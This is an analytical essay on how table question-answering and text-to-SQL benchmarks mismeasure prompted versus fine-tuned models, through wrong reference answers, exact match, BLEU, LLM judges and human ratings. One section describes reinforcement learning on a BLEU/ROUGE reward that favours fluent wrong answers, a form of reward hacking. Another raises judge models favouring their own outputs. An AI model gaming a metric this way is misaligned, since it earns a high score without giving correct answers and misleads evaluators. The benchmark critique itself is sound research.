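FEVEROUS mixes claims based on tables with claims based on text. Chen dropped the text-based claims and tested GPT-3 on the remaining 2,295 in the development set. Chen also reports development-set scores of 75.1% to 82.4% for four fine-tuned systems, but does not say whether those systems were tested on the same 2,295 claims.

If the fine-tuned systems were not scored on the same FEVEROUS claims as GPT-3, the comparison could easily be off by several points. Suppose the best fine-tuned system, which scored 82.4%, answered all of GPT-3's claims plus an equal number of others, and did ten points better on the others. It would then have scored 77.4% on the claims GPT-3 answered, practically the same as GPT-3's best result of 77.2%. The extra claims could also have been harder, in which case fine-tuning's lead was larger than reported. The five-point gap on FEVEROUS is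 therefore much weaker evidence than the gap on TabFact, where Chen used the full original test set.

Later work often uses only part of TabFact too. Ye and colleagues tested on 2,024 claims, compared with 12,779 in Chen's full set. At an accuracy of 89%, the margin of error is about half a point on the full set and 1.4 points on the smaller one. EnoTab leads the next-best system on TabFact by 0.8 points, or about 16 claims. *Chain-of-Query* used only about half of the WikiTableQuestions test set. Scores from these papers often appear in the same results table, even though the systems answered different items.

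### Wrong reference answers

Some reference answers in WikiTableQuestions are wrong. One question asks how many away games an American football team won in a season. The table marks away games with the word "at", and the team won two of them, but the reference answer is 7, the team's total number of wins. Another question asks for the total attendance at a team's first ten games. The figures add up to 76,500, but the reference answer is 76,000.

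Pyo, Seok and Lee (2026), in *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering*, found these errors while comparing their own specialist, fine-tuned to write Python code with a comment before each step, with a Table-R1 model that reasons in words. When the two models gave the same answer and the reference answer differed, they checked the item by hand and corrected the reference if it was clearly wrong. The corrections raised the scores of all the systems they retested by 0.9 to 1.2 points. Table-R1 went from 81.7% to 82.7%, a gain of about 43 questions.

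The effect of wrong references is probably larger than one point. Pyo and colleagues checked only items on which two fine-tuned systems agreed with each other but not with the reference, so they would have missed any item where either system reproduced the annotator's mistake. Their method could therefore only raise these two systems' scores, and they did not retest any prompted general-purpose model.

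Benchmarks for text-to-SQL, a related task, have far more errors. In this task, a system writes a database query to answer a question, and the evaluator compares its result with that of a stored query. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) examines two widely used benchmarks. A program built on OpenAI's o3 model tested each stored query on the database and reported anything suspicious. People then checked every report and looked for similar errors in other items. The review found problems in 263 of 498 items (52.8%) from BIRD and 76 of 121 (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow.

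These rates include ambiguous questions, so they don't mean that more than half of the stored results are wrong. But some results are far off. One BIRD question asks what percentage of a certain type of playing card is available in French. The stored query counts each card once for every language it appears in and returns 13%, when the correct figure is 48%.

Jin and Zhu then took 100 random BIRD items, corrected the 48 that needed it, and reran 16 systems on both versions. Six of the results appear here.

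| System | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73 | 71 | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71 | 69 | 2 | 11 |
| GenaSQL | 64 | 81 | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 62 | 81 | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 58 | 75 | 14 | 5 |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56 | 52 | 15 (tied) | 16 |

After the correction, systems moved five places on average, and the new ranking correlated only weakly with the old one (0.32, where 1 would mean the same order).

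With 100 items, one or two answers can move a system several places in the ranking, so small changes in rank mean little. CHESS's gain of 19 answers is too large to dismiss this way. Some of the gain came from clearer questions, since Jin and Zhu also reworded 19 of them. But CHESS still came first when they corrected only the stored queries.

### Whether a tuned model learns the annotators' habits

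Wrong reference answers might bias a comparison in favor of a fine-tuned model, because it has trained on answers from the same annotators and may have learned to make their mistakes. It would then lose fewer points to those errors than a few-shot model.

Let *q* be the share of test items with a wrong reference. Suppose a system gets a share *a* of the other items right, and reproduces the wrong reference on a share *h* of the faulty ones. Its score is

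(1 − *q*)*a* + *qh*.

If two systems do equally well on the items with correct references, their scores differ by *q*, the share of references that are wrong, times the difference in *h*, the share of those errors that each system reproduces. If 2% of the references are wrong, this difference is at most two points. If half are wrong, and one system reproduces 30% of the errors while the other reproduces 10%, the first gets an undeserved lead of ten points.

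A model can learn only mistakes that follow a pattern. It learns nothing reusable from a slip, such as an annotator writing 76,000 instead of 76,500. But BIRD's annotators often left out DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that makes a query count each thing only once. In Jin and Zhu's sample, the fine-tuned model SFT CodeS-15B left it out on two items and lost both points after the correction. CHESS, which prompts GPT-4o, had used it correctly on the same items and gained both points.

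The rest of the sample shows the same pattern. The four systems that Jin and Zhu list as fine-tuned gained an average of two points from the corrections, while the other twelve gained about ten. Of those twelve, only Contextual-SQL and OpenSearch-SQL lost accuracy, and both use training data. Contextual-SQL chooses among candidate queries with a model trained on BIRD's training set, and OpenSearch-SQL retrieves solved examples for its prompts. But most of the twelve run on GPT-4o, while the fine-tuned systems run on smaller open models, so the difference could also be due to the base model.

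Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, removed this problem by training the same model once on flawed data and once on corrected data. Experts corrected at least one error in 61% of about 2,500 items taken from BIRD's training set. Zhu and Choi then trained Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, with reinforcement learning and tested it on two corrected versions of 498 BIRD items.

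Training on the original BIRD data lowered the model's score by 7.0 points on one version and 5.0 on the other, although that data had almost four times as many items as the corrected data. Training on the corrected data with a simple right-or-wrong reward raised the score by 7.2 and 5.0 points. A more refined reward, which the run on the original data had also used, added 2.8 and 3.8 points. In a separate test, a model trained on uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly in only five of the 30 problems that needed it.

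This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model its annotators' habits. It doesn't show how many points a model gains from those habits on a flawed test set, because Zhu and Choi scored the models on corrected versions of BIRD. Their training was also unusually vulnerable to errors in the reference queries, since it rewarded a query only if its result matched the reference query's result.

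The effect on WikiTableQuestions is probably much smaller. Pasupat and Liang kept only questions on which at least two workers gave the same answer, which should have removed most careless mistakes. It would not remove a misreading that two workers shared, and the training methods described so far can pass that on. To prepare their training data, Pyo and colleagues gave a larger model the reference answer after a failed attempt and had it revise its program. For the football question, a program that counts all the wins would match the reference answer of 7, but one that correctly counts the away wins would not. Yang and colleagues likewise kept DeepSeek-R1's reasoning only when its final answer matched the reference.

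### Rivals left out and rivals copied

Many results tables consist mostly of scores from other papers, and the choice of scores can decide which system appears to win. In Chen's list for WikiTableQuestions, the best fine-tuned system scores 52.7%, four points above Codex. The list omits TAPEX, which had reached about 57% on this benchmark and is included in Chen's list for TabFact. It also omits OmniTab, another table specialist from 2022, which scored about 63%. Adding these two would widen the gap between Codex and the best fine-tuned system from four points to about 14.

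But the list also leaves out the strongest prompted system, Binder, which writes queries and scored 64.6% with the same Codex model. Chen discusses Binder but does not list its score. If the list had included every system from 2022, prompting and fine-tuning would have been nearly tied on WikiTableQuestions, and Codex with two demonstrations and no tools would have been far behind both. The omissions therefore made simple prompting look better than it was, but they did not hide a clear win for fine-tuning.

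Comparisons can also be unfair when scores are copied from earlier papers. Yang and colleagues copied the scores of most older specialists because those models could not accept long enough inputs for a fair test. They warn that these scores may come from sampled or filtered data. If a developer had left out the longest tables, for example, the copied score would come from an easier test than the one used for Table-R1.

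Some of the copied scores can't be a fair measure of the model's ability. TableLLM-13B has 21.5% on FEVEROUS, where nearly all claims are either supported or refuted, so guessing between those two labels would get almost half of them right. Most of its outputs were probably not labels, because choosing the wrong label that often would require an ability to tell supported claims from refuted ones. TableLLM-13B scored 69.0% on TabFact. If it was equally accurate on FEVEROUS whenever it gave a readable verdict, then it gave one for only about 31% of the claims. TableBenchLLM, another specialist, has 27.1% on TabFact and 42.3% on FEVEROUS, probably for the same reason. Users can reasonably count such failures against these models, but the scores are very weak evidence about whether fine-tuning can teach a model to check claims.

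The choice of rival also affects how a paper's text describes its results. Yang and colleagues write that their best BLEU score on FeTaQA, 32.7, is well above any other model's best, which they give as DeepSeek-R1's 26.2. But their results table lists TableLlama at 39.0. Although that score is copied, TableLlama is the most comparable rival they list because it was also trained on FeTaQA.

Evaluators can avoid some of this by running the rival systems themselves with current models. Zhu and Choi reran OpenSearch-SQL with GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o, and it scored 88.2% on the fully corrected BIRD items. With GPT-4o, it had scored 69% on Jin and Zhu's corrected sample. The items were different, but the newer model probably explains most of the gap. Zhu and Choi's own fine-tuned model scored 93.8%, which is 5.6 points above the updated rival and about 25 points above the old score.

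### Benchmarks with little room left

By the spring of 2025, DeepSeek-V3 had matched the human score of about 92% on TabFact, and Table-R1's best version was about a point behind. At this level, a difference of a point or two between a prompted and a fine-tuned system may only show which one agrees more often with doubtful labels. A tie on TabFact is no longer good evidence that the two approaches are equally capable.

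WikiTableQuestions leaves a little more room for improvement. The highest score in Yang and colleagues' comparison was 85.4%, under lenient answer checking. Pyo and colleagues trained a small model to choose between the answers of their code-writing specialist and Table-R1. It scored 84.3%, or 85.3% after they corrected the reference answers. At least one of the two specialists was right on 89% of the questions. Of the 478 questions that both missed, about one in eleven had a clearly wrong reference answer. Some of the remaining errors are therefore real failures, but a system that answered every question correctly would still score below 100%.

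Harder questions can make the same tables useful for testing again. For *CRT-QA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), annotators worked with ChatGPT to write 1,000 questions about tables from TabFact. One asks whether playing in the Bundesliga made a team more likely to compete in Europe. To answer it, a system has to decide what counts as evidence, group the seasons by league and compare them. GPT-4 got 56.3% right with few-shot prompting in 2023. The collection also has 256 questions that the table cannot answer or that have no definite answer. WikiTableQuestions has no such category, so a specialist trained only on its questions is not trained to decline. With a prompted model, testers can at least add an instruction that allows declining.

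For *WildTableBench*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) changed the tables as well. They collected 402 screenshots, scans and photographs of tables from forums and other websites, including train timetables, match schedules and nutrition labels. People wrote or checked 928 questions about them. Some ask what would happen to a total if certain rows were removed, and others depend on cell colour.

Of the 21 models Huang and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro did best with 67.9%, and all the others scored below 50%. GPT-5.2 got 46.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 got 45.7%. On true-or-false questions, the task that TabFact tests, Gemini 3 Pro got 71.6% and GPT-5.2 got 56.7%, not far above chance. Huang and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped for cells further down or to the right in the table. Several stronger models have come out since, so these scores don't show the current limit.

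*WildTableBench* does not show whether prompting or fine-tuning works better, because all 21 models it tests are general-purpose. Its scores also combine reading an image with reasoning about its contents, whereas the older benchmarks supply the table as text. But it does show that a model can do very well on tidy Wikipedia tables and still fail on the tables people post online. One advantage of such a test for comparing the two approaches is that the best score is still far enough below 100% for one system to be clearly better than another, which is no longer true of TabFact.

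## What automatic scores reward

Even when the reference answer is right, a scoring program still needs a way to check whether a differently worded answer means the same thing. A fine-tuned model has trained on thousands of reference answers from the same benchmark and has learned to phrase its answers like them. A prompted model may get just as many questions right but phrase its answers differently, so any score that depends on wording will tend to favour the fine-tuned model. The size of this advantage depends on the scorer.

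### Exact match and the form of an answer

The reference answer to "total wins by belgian riders?" is 7. Under exact match, "7" counts as correct, while "7 wins" and "The Belgian riders won seven rounds" count as wrong. Yang and colleagues rewarded Table-R1 for exact matches and a fixed format, which discourages answers like the last two.

A correct answer can also differ from the reference by more than a few extra words. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) discusses a question about how long a national football team has existed. The reference answer is "since 1908". A model correctly worked out that the team had existed for 91 years by June 1999, but this answer would fail any string comparison with the reference.

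Exact match marks a correct answer wrong if its wording differs from the reference. Suppose a fine-tuned system and a prompted system both answer 75% of the questions correctly, but 2% of the fine-tuned system's answers and 10% of the prompted system's are correct but worded differently from the reference. Exact match then gives them scores of 73% and 65%, so the fine-tuned system leads by eight points only because of wording.

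An evaluator can reduce *d* by asking for a short answer, but not every model complies. *AraTable* (Alshaikh, Alghanmi and Jeawak, 2025) tested four general-purpose models on a benchmark of Arabic tables and told them to answer without explanation. One model, Jais, still wrote long, repetitive answers.

### What looser matching changes

Pyo and colleagues scored the same WikiTableQuestions outputs in two ways. Their "fuzzy match" accepts minor differences in form, such as a different date format or a qualifier added to a name, though they do not state the exact rule.

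| Model, after fine-tuning | Exact match | Fuzzy match | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.0 | 66.9 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 63.7 | 68.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.7 | 69.3 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2 | 69.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 66.0 | 70.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 66.4 | 71.2 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 67.4 | 72.1 | 4.7 |

The largest difference, 4.9 points, corresponds to about 213 questions. Changing the scorer matters as much here as the four-point gap in 2022 between prompted Codex and the best fine-tuned system on Chen's list. But changing the scorer hardly affects the ranking of these seven models, presumably because they all learned to answer in the same way.

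All seven models had trained on questions from this benchmark, but their answers still did not match the references reliably. Some mismatches probably come from the Python code these models write, which can change date formats. The comparison includes no prompted model, so it can't show whether one would lose more than five points.

"Exact match" can also mean different things in different papers. The survey *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many evaluators now convert answers to a standard form before comparing them, but they use different rules, which can make comparisons between systems misleading. Papers can also disagree about which score an earlier study used. Cao and Liu (2025) say in *TableMaster* that they follow Liu, Wang and Chen in using exact match, while Pyo and colleagues list Liu, Wang and Chen's 73.6% as a fuzzy-match result.

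This makes some close comparisons impossible to settle. Cao and Liu's prompted system, running on GPT-4o mini, scored 78.1% on WikiTableQuestions with exact match. The Llama version of Table-R1 trained with reinforcement learning scored 81.2%, but under a more lenient scoring rule. Pyo and colleagues' two scorers differed by more than this three-point gap on every one of their models.

### Rechecking the failures

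Under Table-R1's more generous rule, when an answer fails exact match, GPT-4.1 mini compares it with the reference. This recheck can only raise a score. Yang and colleagues also applied it to the general-purpose models, which should have removed much of the advantage of knowing the expected format. They don't report the scores before the recheck, so readers can't tell which models gained most.

The result depends on the judge's instructions. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, is not given the question or the table. Its instructions are to accept a phrase with the same meaning, accept a number within a tolerance of 0.01, and check that the response contains every item in the reference. They don't mention extra items. If the question were which Belgian riders won a round, a response naming all ten riders in the table would satisfy the rule about items, although the judge is also asked whether the response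 is "fully correct". *TableVista* (2026), which also has a language model recheck exact-match failures, gives its judge the question and allows additions only if they are valid. Its instructions also say not to accept 20 when the answer is 2, or 13.5 when it is 13.

Numerical tolerances can also cause scoring errors. Pyo and colleagues describe a question about average attendance for which a Table-R1 model added the figures correctly but divided wrongly, answering 918.67 instead of 922. The error is 3.33, or 0.4% of the correct value. Yang and colleagues don't specify in their prompt whether the tolerance of 0.01 is absolute or relative, so a judge that applied it as 1% would accept the wrong average.

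*AraTable* allows a numeric answer to differ from the reference by up to 0.005. One model answered 4.50% where the reference was 4.51%, and the two judges, after first disagreeing, both rejected the answer because the difference is 0.01. But the same rules treat 25% and 0.25 as equal. Written as decimals, the model's answer is 0.0450 and the reference is 0.0451, a difference well within the tolerance.

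### BLEU on a question about The Simpsons

The formula for BLEU, the usual score on FeTaQA, is

BLEU = 100 × *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4).

Here *p*ₙ is the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a repeated sequence counted at most as many times as it appears in the reference. *B* is the penalty for short outputs. It is 1 when the output's word count *c* is larger than the reference's word count *r*, and *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise.

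One FeTaQA question is whether the actor Joshua Jackson ever starred in The Simpsons. The table lists his roles, including Jesse Grass in The Simpsons in 2000 and Brian in another series, Cubix, in 2001. The 21-word reference answer begins "In 2000, Joshua Jackson starred in the Simpsons" and continues "voicing the character of Jesse Grass in the episode 'Lisa the Tree Hugger'".

A short correct answer would be "Yes, he voiced Jesse Grass in the series." For a wrong answer, take the reference and replace "Jesse Grass" with "Brian", as if the model had read the wrong row. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the scores are as follows:

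| | Short correct answer | Wrong answer worded like the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 8 | 20 |
| *p*₁ | 4/8 | 19/20 |
| *p*₂ | 3/7 | 17/19 |
| *p*₃ | 2/6 | 15/18 |
| *p*₄ | 1/5 | 13/17 |
| *B* | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| BLEU | 6.8 | 81.6 |

The wrong answer scores 12 times as high as the correct one. Most of the correct answer's loss comes from the length penalty. Without it, the correct answer would score about 35, still less than half the wrong answer's score.

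Long answers lose points too. Suppose a model writes the reference word for word and then adds 21 more words of accurate detail. Its BLEU score falls from 100 to about 48 because about half of its word sequences don't appear in the reference, even though BLEU has no separate penalty for long answers. A model scores best by writing about as much as the annotators did and using the same words, both of which it can learn from the training set.

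In practice, BLEU adds up the matches and lengths over the whole test set before it applies the formula, so a consistent habit affects the score far more than one odd answer. If all of a system's answers were half as long as the references, the penalty alone would remove 63% of its score. Nan and colleagues, who built FeTaQA, used sacreBLEU, a standard program that also counts punctuation marks and would give slightly different figures for the two answers above.

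### Why GPT-4 scored below GPT-3.5

On FeTaQA, Zhang and colleagues report BLEU scores of 39.1 for TableLlama, 26.5 for GPT-3.5 and 21.7 for GPT-4.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on 12 of the 14 test sets in the same paper. The two exceptions were FeTaQA and ToTTo, the only ones scored with BLEU. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's longer answers. They don't report the lengths, but BLEU's formula would lower the scores of longer answers, and it is hard to see why else GPT-4 would fall behind on exactly these two. Longer answers must also account for some of TableLlama's 17-point lead over GPT-4, though we can't tell how much from BLEU.

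Another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments shows that BLEU can fall sharply even as accuracy rises. They trained one model only on HiTab, whose answers are short. Its accuracy on WikiSQL, another set of short-answer questions, rose from 15.6% to 32.9%, while its BLEU score on FeTaQA fell from 8.5 to 2.1. The model had become better at finding answers in tables, but it had presumably also learned to give them in a word or two.

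Two Table-R1 models trained by reinforcement learning on short-answer questions only show a similar pattern. Their accuracy on WikiTableQuestions rose to about 80%, but their BLEU scores on FeTaQA fell from 21.0 to 14.1 for Qwen and from 21.7 to 12.3 for Llama. Someone who saw only the FeTaQA scores would conclude that the training had damaged the models' understanding of tables.

### Training on the test metric

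Yang and colleagues trained the main Table-R1 models on FeTaQA with a reward made up of BLEU and ROUGE-L, and they use the same two scores to test the models. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference answer, even with other words in between.

| Model | FeTaQA (BLEU) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 21.0 |
| – distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 25.3 |
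| – reinforcement learning | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 21.7 |
| – distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 26.0 |
| – reinforcement learning | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.2 |

The distilled models learned to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's answers, and their BLEU scores on FeTaQA were almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's. The models trained by reinforcement learning with BLEU as the reward scored five to seven points higher. But the distilled models did slightly better on the three in-domain benchmarks with short answers or verdicts. The simplest explanation for this reversal is that reinforcement learning taught the models to write more like FeTaQA's references.

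On the Simpsons question, this reward favors the wrong answer. ROUGE-L, scaled from 0 to 1, is 0.93 for the wrong answer about Brian and 0.28 for the short correct answer. Averaging ROUGE-L with BLEU on the same scale gives rewards of 0.87 and 0.17. If a model produced both answers among its 16 attempts, training would make the wrong one more probable relative to the correct one.

If all the attempts are already written in the style of the reference, an answer with the right name earns 1.0 and one with the wrong name earns 0.87, so training on this reward does encourage some accuracy. But that difference of 0.13 is much smaller than the 0.83 that a correct answer loses for being written in a different style. A fluent answer with one wrong fact still earns most of the reward, although Yang and colleagues argue that mixing rule-based and metric-based rewards limits reward hacking, which means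 earning a high reward without doing the task well. Their argument may hold for gibberish.

Training on the test metric is legitimate, and it makes sense if the goal is to write like FeTaQA's annotators. But it teaches the model what kinds of answers score well, which a prompted model hasn't been trained to do. A five-point lead in BLEU is therefore weak evidence that the trained model gives better answers.

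### Language models as judges

Wolff and Hulsebos tested whether automatic scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They took 350 questions from TQA-Bench, a collection of questions about several related tables, and had a language model write a full answer to each from a single table row. For half the questions, they first replaced the correct value in that row with another from the same column, so the answer would sound plausible but be wrong. People then checked the answers.

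Neither BLEU nor BERTScore could separate the two groups. BERTScore compares texts using the lists of numbers that BERT computes for their words, so it can give credit for a synonym, but it also rates two different figures as very similar. In an example from another dataset, an answer that correctly gave the population of Dawson City as 1,375 had a BERTScore of 0.83, and an answer that gave it as 45,000 had 0.81. For the football question above, the wrong answer scored slightly higher than the correct one on both measures.

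This test was especially hard for BLEU because the answers were whole sentences and the references were single values or short phrases. Every BLEU score in the two examples was below 1.5. FeTaQA's references are sentences, so BLEU has more to compare there.

Wolff and Hulsebos then used Qwen2.5-32B as a judge. It saw the question, the reference and the answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. It recognised 95.8% of the correct answers and 98% of the incorrect ones. (The paper's table gives 99.2% for the incorrect ones.)

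Let *a* be a system's true accuracy, *s* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. The judge then reports an accuracy of

*as* + (1 − *a*)*f*.

A system that is 80% correct would score 0.80 × 0.958 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.770, or about 77%. With the table's figure for wrong answers, it would score 76.8%. The judge's score is about three points too low for this system and, by the same formula, slightly too high for one that is less than about 32% correct.

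If *s* and *f* are the same for both systems, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by *s* − *f*, which is 0.94 here, so a ten-point lead becomes 9.4 points. The comparison can mislead if *s* or *f* differs between the systems. Suppose both are 80% correct, but the judge accepts 98% of the tuned system's correct answers and only 90% of the prompted system's, perhaps because the prompted system's answers are longer. With *f* at 2% for both, the reported accuracies are 78.8% for the tuned system and 72.4% for the prompted one.

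Other papers give only an overall rate of agreement between the judge and people. In *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025), the judge, GPT-4o, agreed with a person on 96 of 100 answers. The score would be four points too low if all four disagreements were correct answers that the judge rejected, but exactly right if it rejected two correct answers and accepted two wrong ones. In *SciTaRC* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tables, the judge disagreed with people on six of 245 answers from GPT-4o and on 11 of 245 from the much smaller Llama-3-8B. The difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason to check a judge separately for each system.

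A single yes-or-no score also works poorly when an answer has several parts. For example, one reference answer in *SciTaRC* names three languages and the model each applies to. *TableEval* (2025) has its judge check each part of such an answer separately, and *RUST-BENCH* (2025) has its judge give a score from 0 to 5. Both methods can give partial credit, unlike exact match, but the resulting scores can't be compared with a percentage of fully correct answers.

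### The same answers in two styles

*AraTable* directly tests whether style affects a judge. Because Jais wrote long answers, Alshaikh and colleagues had two people extract the short answer from each one. They submitted the short and full versions for evaluation as if they came from different models. The evaluators were nine native Arabic speakers, working in three rounds, and two language models, Qwen and one the paper calls 4O. All followed the same rules, which accept any wording with the right meaning.

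These are the shares of Jais's answers, in percent, that each of them judged correct:

| Source of the tables | Version | People | Qwen | 4O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Short | 49 | 51 | 46 |
| Wikipedia | Full | 49 | 52 | 34 |
| Real-world data | Short | 31 | 38 | 26 |
| Real-world data | Full | 31 | 36 | 15 |
| Generated by a language model | Short | 45 | 53 | 47 |
| Generated by a language model | Full | 45 | 52 | 41 |

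People gave both versions the same score, but 4O scored the full version 12 points lower on the Wikipedia tables and 11 points lower on the real-world data. People judged 31% of the full answers on the real-world data correct, while 4O accepted only 15% in total, so it must have rejected at least half of the correct ones. This is far from the 95.8% that Wolff and Hulsebos measured for their judge on shorter answers in English.

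4O also scored the three other models two to seven points too low on Wikipedia and real-world tables. Qwen's scores for those models were within two points of the human scores, but it gave Jais 38% when Jais was right 31% of the time, so it must have accepted roughly a tenth of the wrong answers. Error rates measured on one set of answers therefore don't carry over to another.

A model trained on short references gives short answers, while a prompted model often adds an explanation, so a judge like 4O would favour the tuned system for much the same reason BLEU does. A judge like Qwen would instead help whichever system is wrong more often.

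Alshaikh and colleagues reduced both problems by showing each judge the cases where it had disagreed with the other. The judge had to use the rules to argue for both verdicts, then decide again. Afterwards, Qwen's totals matched the human totals for every model on the Wikipedia and real-world tables. The score 4O gave the full Jais answers on Wikipedia tables rose from 34% to 44%, still five points too low. Equal totals don't prove that Qwen agreed with people on every answer, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

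A judge model may also favour its own writing. Alshaikh and colleagues cite an experiment by Panickssery and colleagues in which language models tended to prefer their own outputs, especially models that were better at recognising them. This should matter less when the judge checks an answer against a reference than when it chooses between two essays. But in the Table-R1 comparison, GPT-4.1 mini rechecked its own failed answers as well as the other models'. It scored 69.5% on WikiTableQuestions, while the larger GPT-4.1 scored 68.0%. A slight preference for its own answers could explain why it scored higher than the larger model.

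## Human evaluation of correctness

Wolff and Hulsebos could measure their judge model's error rates only because people had checked the answers first. Human ratings also produced the best-known result in favour of prompting on FeTaQA, that GPT-3 was correct 84% of the time and a fine-tuned T5-large 54.8%. But these percentages come from separate evaluations with different answers and scales, so some of the 29-point gap may not be due to the models.

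### Four criteria

Nan and colleagues had raters judge each FeTaQA answer on four criteria. An answer is fluent if it is natural and grammatical, and correct if it gives the right information. It is adequate if it contains everything the question asks for, and faithful if the table supports it, especially the cells that annotators highlighted as the basis for the reference answer.

An answer can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Localize, Retrieve and Fuse*, print several systems' answers to a question about the runner Leandro de Oliveira: which country did he represent at the 2011 World Cross Country Championships, and how did he place? The table lists him as 73rd in the 12 km race and 17th in the team event. Applied to shortened versions of three answers, the definitions give these verdicts:

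| Answer | Fluent | Correct | Adequate | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He represented Brazil and came 73rd in the 12 km race. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He represented Brazil. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| He represented Brazil and came 17th. | Yes | No | Yes | Debatable |

Zhao, Liu and colleagues treat the last answer as a hallucination, but 17th is in the table as the team's placing, so a more lenient rater might call it a misreading. They also fault another system for leaving out the 12 km race, which the reference answer includes but the question didn't ask about. Raters who compare an answer with the reference will therefore be stricter about adequacy than raters who compare it with the question.

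An answer can also fail on faithfulness alone. If a model added the runner's birthplace from memory and got it right, the answer would still be correct and adequate, but the table would not support all of it.

Another hard case is an answer in which GPT-3 gave the dates a politician left office instead of the dates he took office. The sentence is fluent and all its dates are in the table, so a rater who only looked for the dates, without checking the whole claim, would call it faithful.

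Lists make the difference between correctness and adequacy easier to measure. For *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions with lists as answers, graders marked each of 3,313 list items as correct or incorrect. This gives precision, the share of the listed items that are right, and recall, the share of the right items that the list includes. For example, three of the four Belgian riders in the motocross table won a round. An answer that names only Geboers and De Coster has a precision of 2/2 and a recall of 2/3, while one that names all four Belgians has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/3. A single yes-or-no mark wouldn't distinguish the missing winner in the first answer from the extra rider in the second.

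*ToTTo* (2020), the collection from which FeTaQA took its answers, measures precision by faithfulness, and one unsupported detail makes a sentence unfaithful. It measures recall by the percentage of highlighted cells that the sentence covers.

### Where 84% and 54.8% come from

The figure for T5-large dates from 2021, when Nan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on FeTaQA. They also built a two-step pipeline in which TAPAS selects cells and another T5 model turns them into a sentence. Five internal annotators then rated 100 items. For each item, they saw the question, the table with its highlighted cells, and three answers: one from each system and the reference. They scored every criterion from 1 to 5, and Nan and colleagues report the percentage of scores that were 4 or 5. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which fits 500 pooled ratings, so 54.8% means 274 favourable ratings.

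In 2022, Chen reported yes-or-no ratings of 100 GPT-3 answers on the same four criteria, alongside the older results. Chen does not say who the raters were or how many there were. The table below combines both evaluations. Its adequacy figures for the older systems and the reference answers come from Nan and colleagues because Chen copied them incorrectly.

| Source of the answers | Fluent | Correct | Adequate | Faithful |
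|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, fine-tuned | 85.2 | 25.4 | 8.4 | 23.6 |
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 94.6 | 54.8 | 48.4 | 50.4 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 98.0 | 84.0 | 78.0 | 90.0 |
| Reference answers | 95.0 | 92.4 | 90.6 | 95.6 |

Human raters score T5-large and GPT-3 almost equally on fluency, and GPT-3's large leads are all on the other measures. T5-large nevertheless scores higher than GPT-3 on BLEU. It even beats the much newer GPT-4o, by 30.5 to 24.9 in Cao and Liu's comparison.

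Chen describes GPT-3's lead in correctness, adequacy and faithfulness as "more than 30%". In percentage points, only the faithfulness lead is that large, at 39.6. The correctness lead is 29.2 points (84 versus 54.8). In relative terms, all three leads exceed 30%, and the correctness lead is about 53%.

### How much of the gap the rating could explain

Here is how the two exercises differed:

| | T5-large | GPT-3 |
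|---|---|---|
| Raters | Five internal annotators | Not described |
| Items | 100 | A separate sample of 100 |
| Scale | 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counted | Yes or no |
| Other answers to the same question | The reference and the pipeline's answer | None mentioned |
| Names of the systems hidden | Not stated | Not stated |

The change of scale probably helped GPT-3. An answer that gets one of two facts right might receive a 3 from Nan and colleagues' annotators, which counts as a failure, but a yes from a yes-or-no rater. For T5-large, 45.2% of the correctness ratings were 3 or lower. A yes-or-no rater would have to accept about two-thirds of these to close the whole gap, which seems too many. Accepting a quarter would be believable and would add 11 points to T5-large's score. Nan and colleagues don't report how many of the ratings were 3s.

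Some evidence suggests that prompted models also do well on the stricter scale. *H-STAR* (Abhyankar, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used the same format as Nan and colleagues, with five internal annotators, and counted scores of 4 or 5 as success. Its prompted system, which first cuts the table down to the relevant rows and columns, was correct in 87.6% of ratings. The system is more elaborate than Chen's, and annotators may be generous to their own team's work, but the result makes it unlikely that GPT-3 reached 84% only because its answers were marked yes or no.

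A second team got similar ratings for few-shot prompting, which suggests that Chen's raters weren't unusually lenient. Nahid and Rafiei, in *TabSQLify* (2024), rated 100 answers from Chen's prompting method run on GPT-3.5 and found 82% correct, 75% adequate and 87% faithful, all within three points of Chen's figures. This isn't an exact replication, because the model was newer than Chen's.

Nobody has done this for T5-large. Both *TabSQLify* and *H-STAR* copy its 54.8% from the earlier work, so the figure still depends on one group of annotators in 2021. Those annotators could see the complete reference answer, which makes an incomplete answer look worse.

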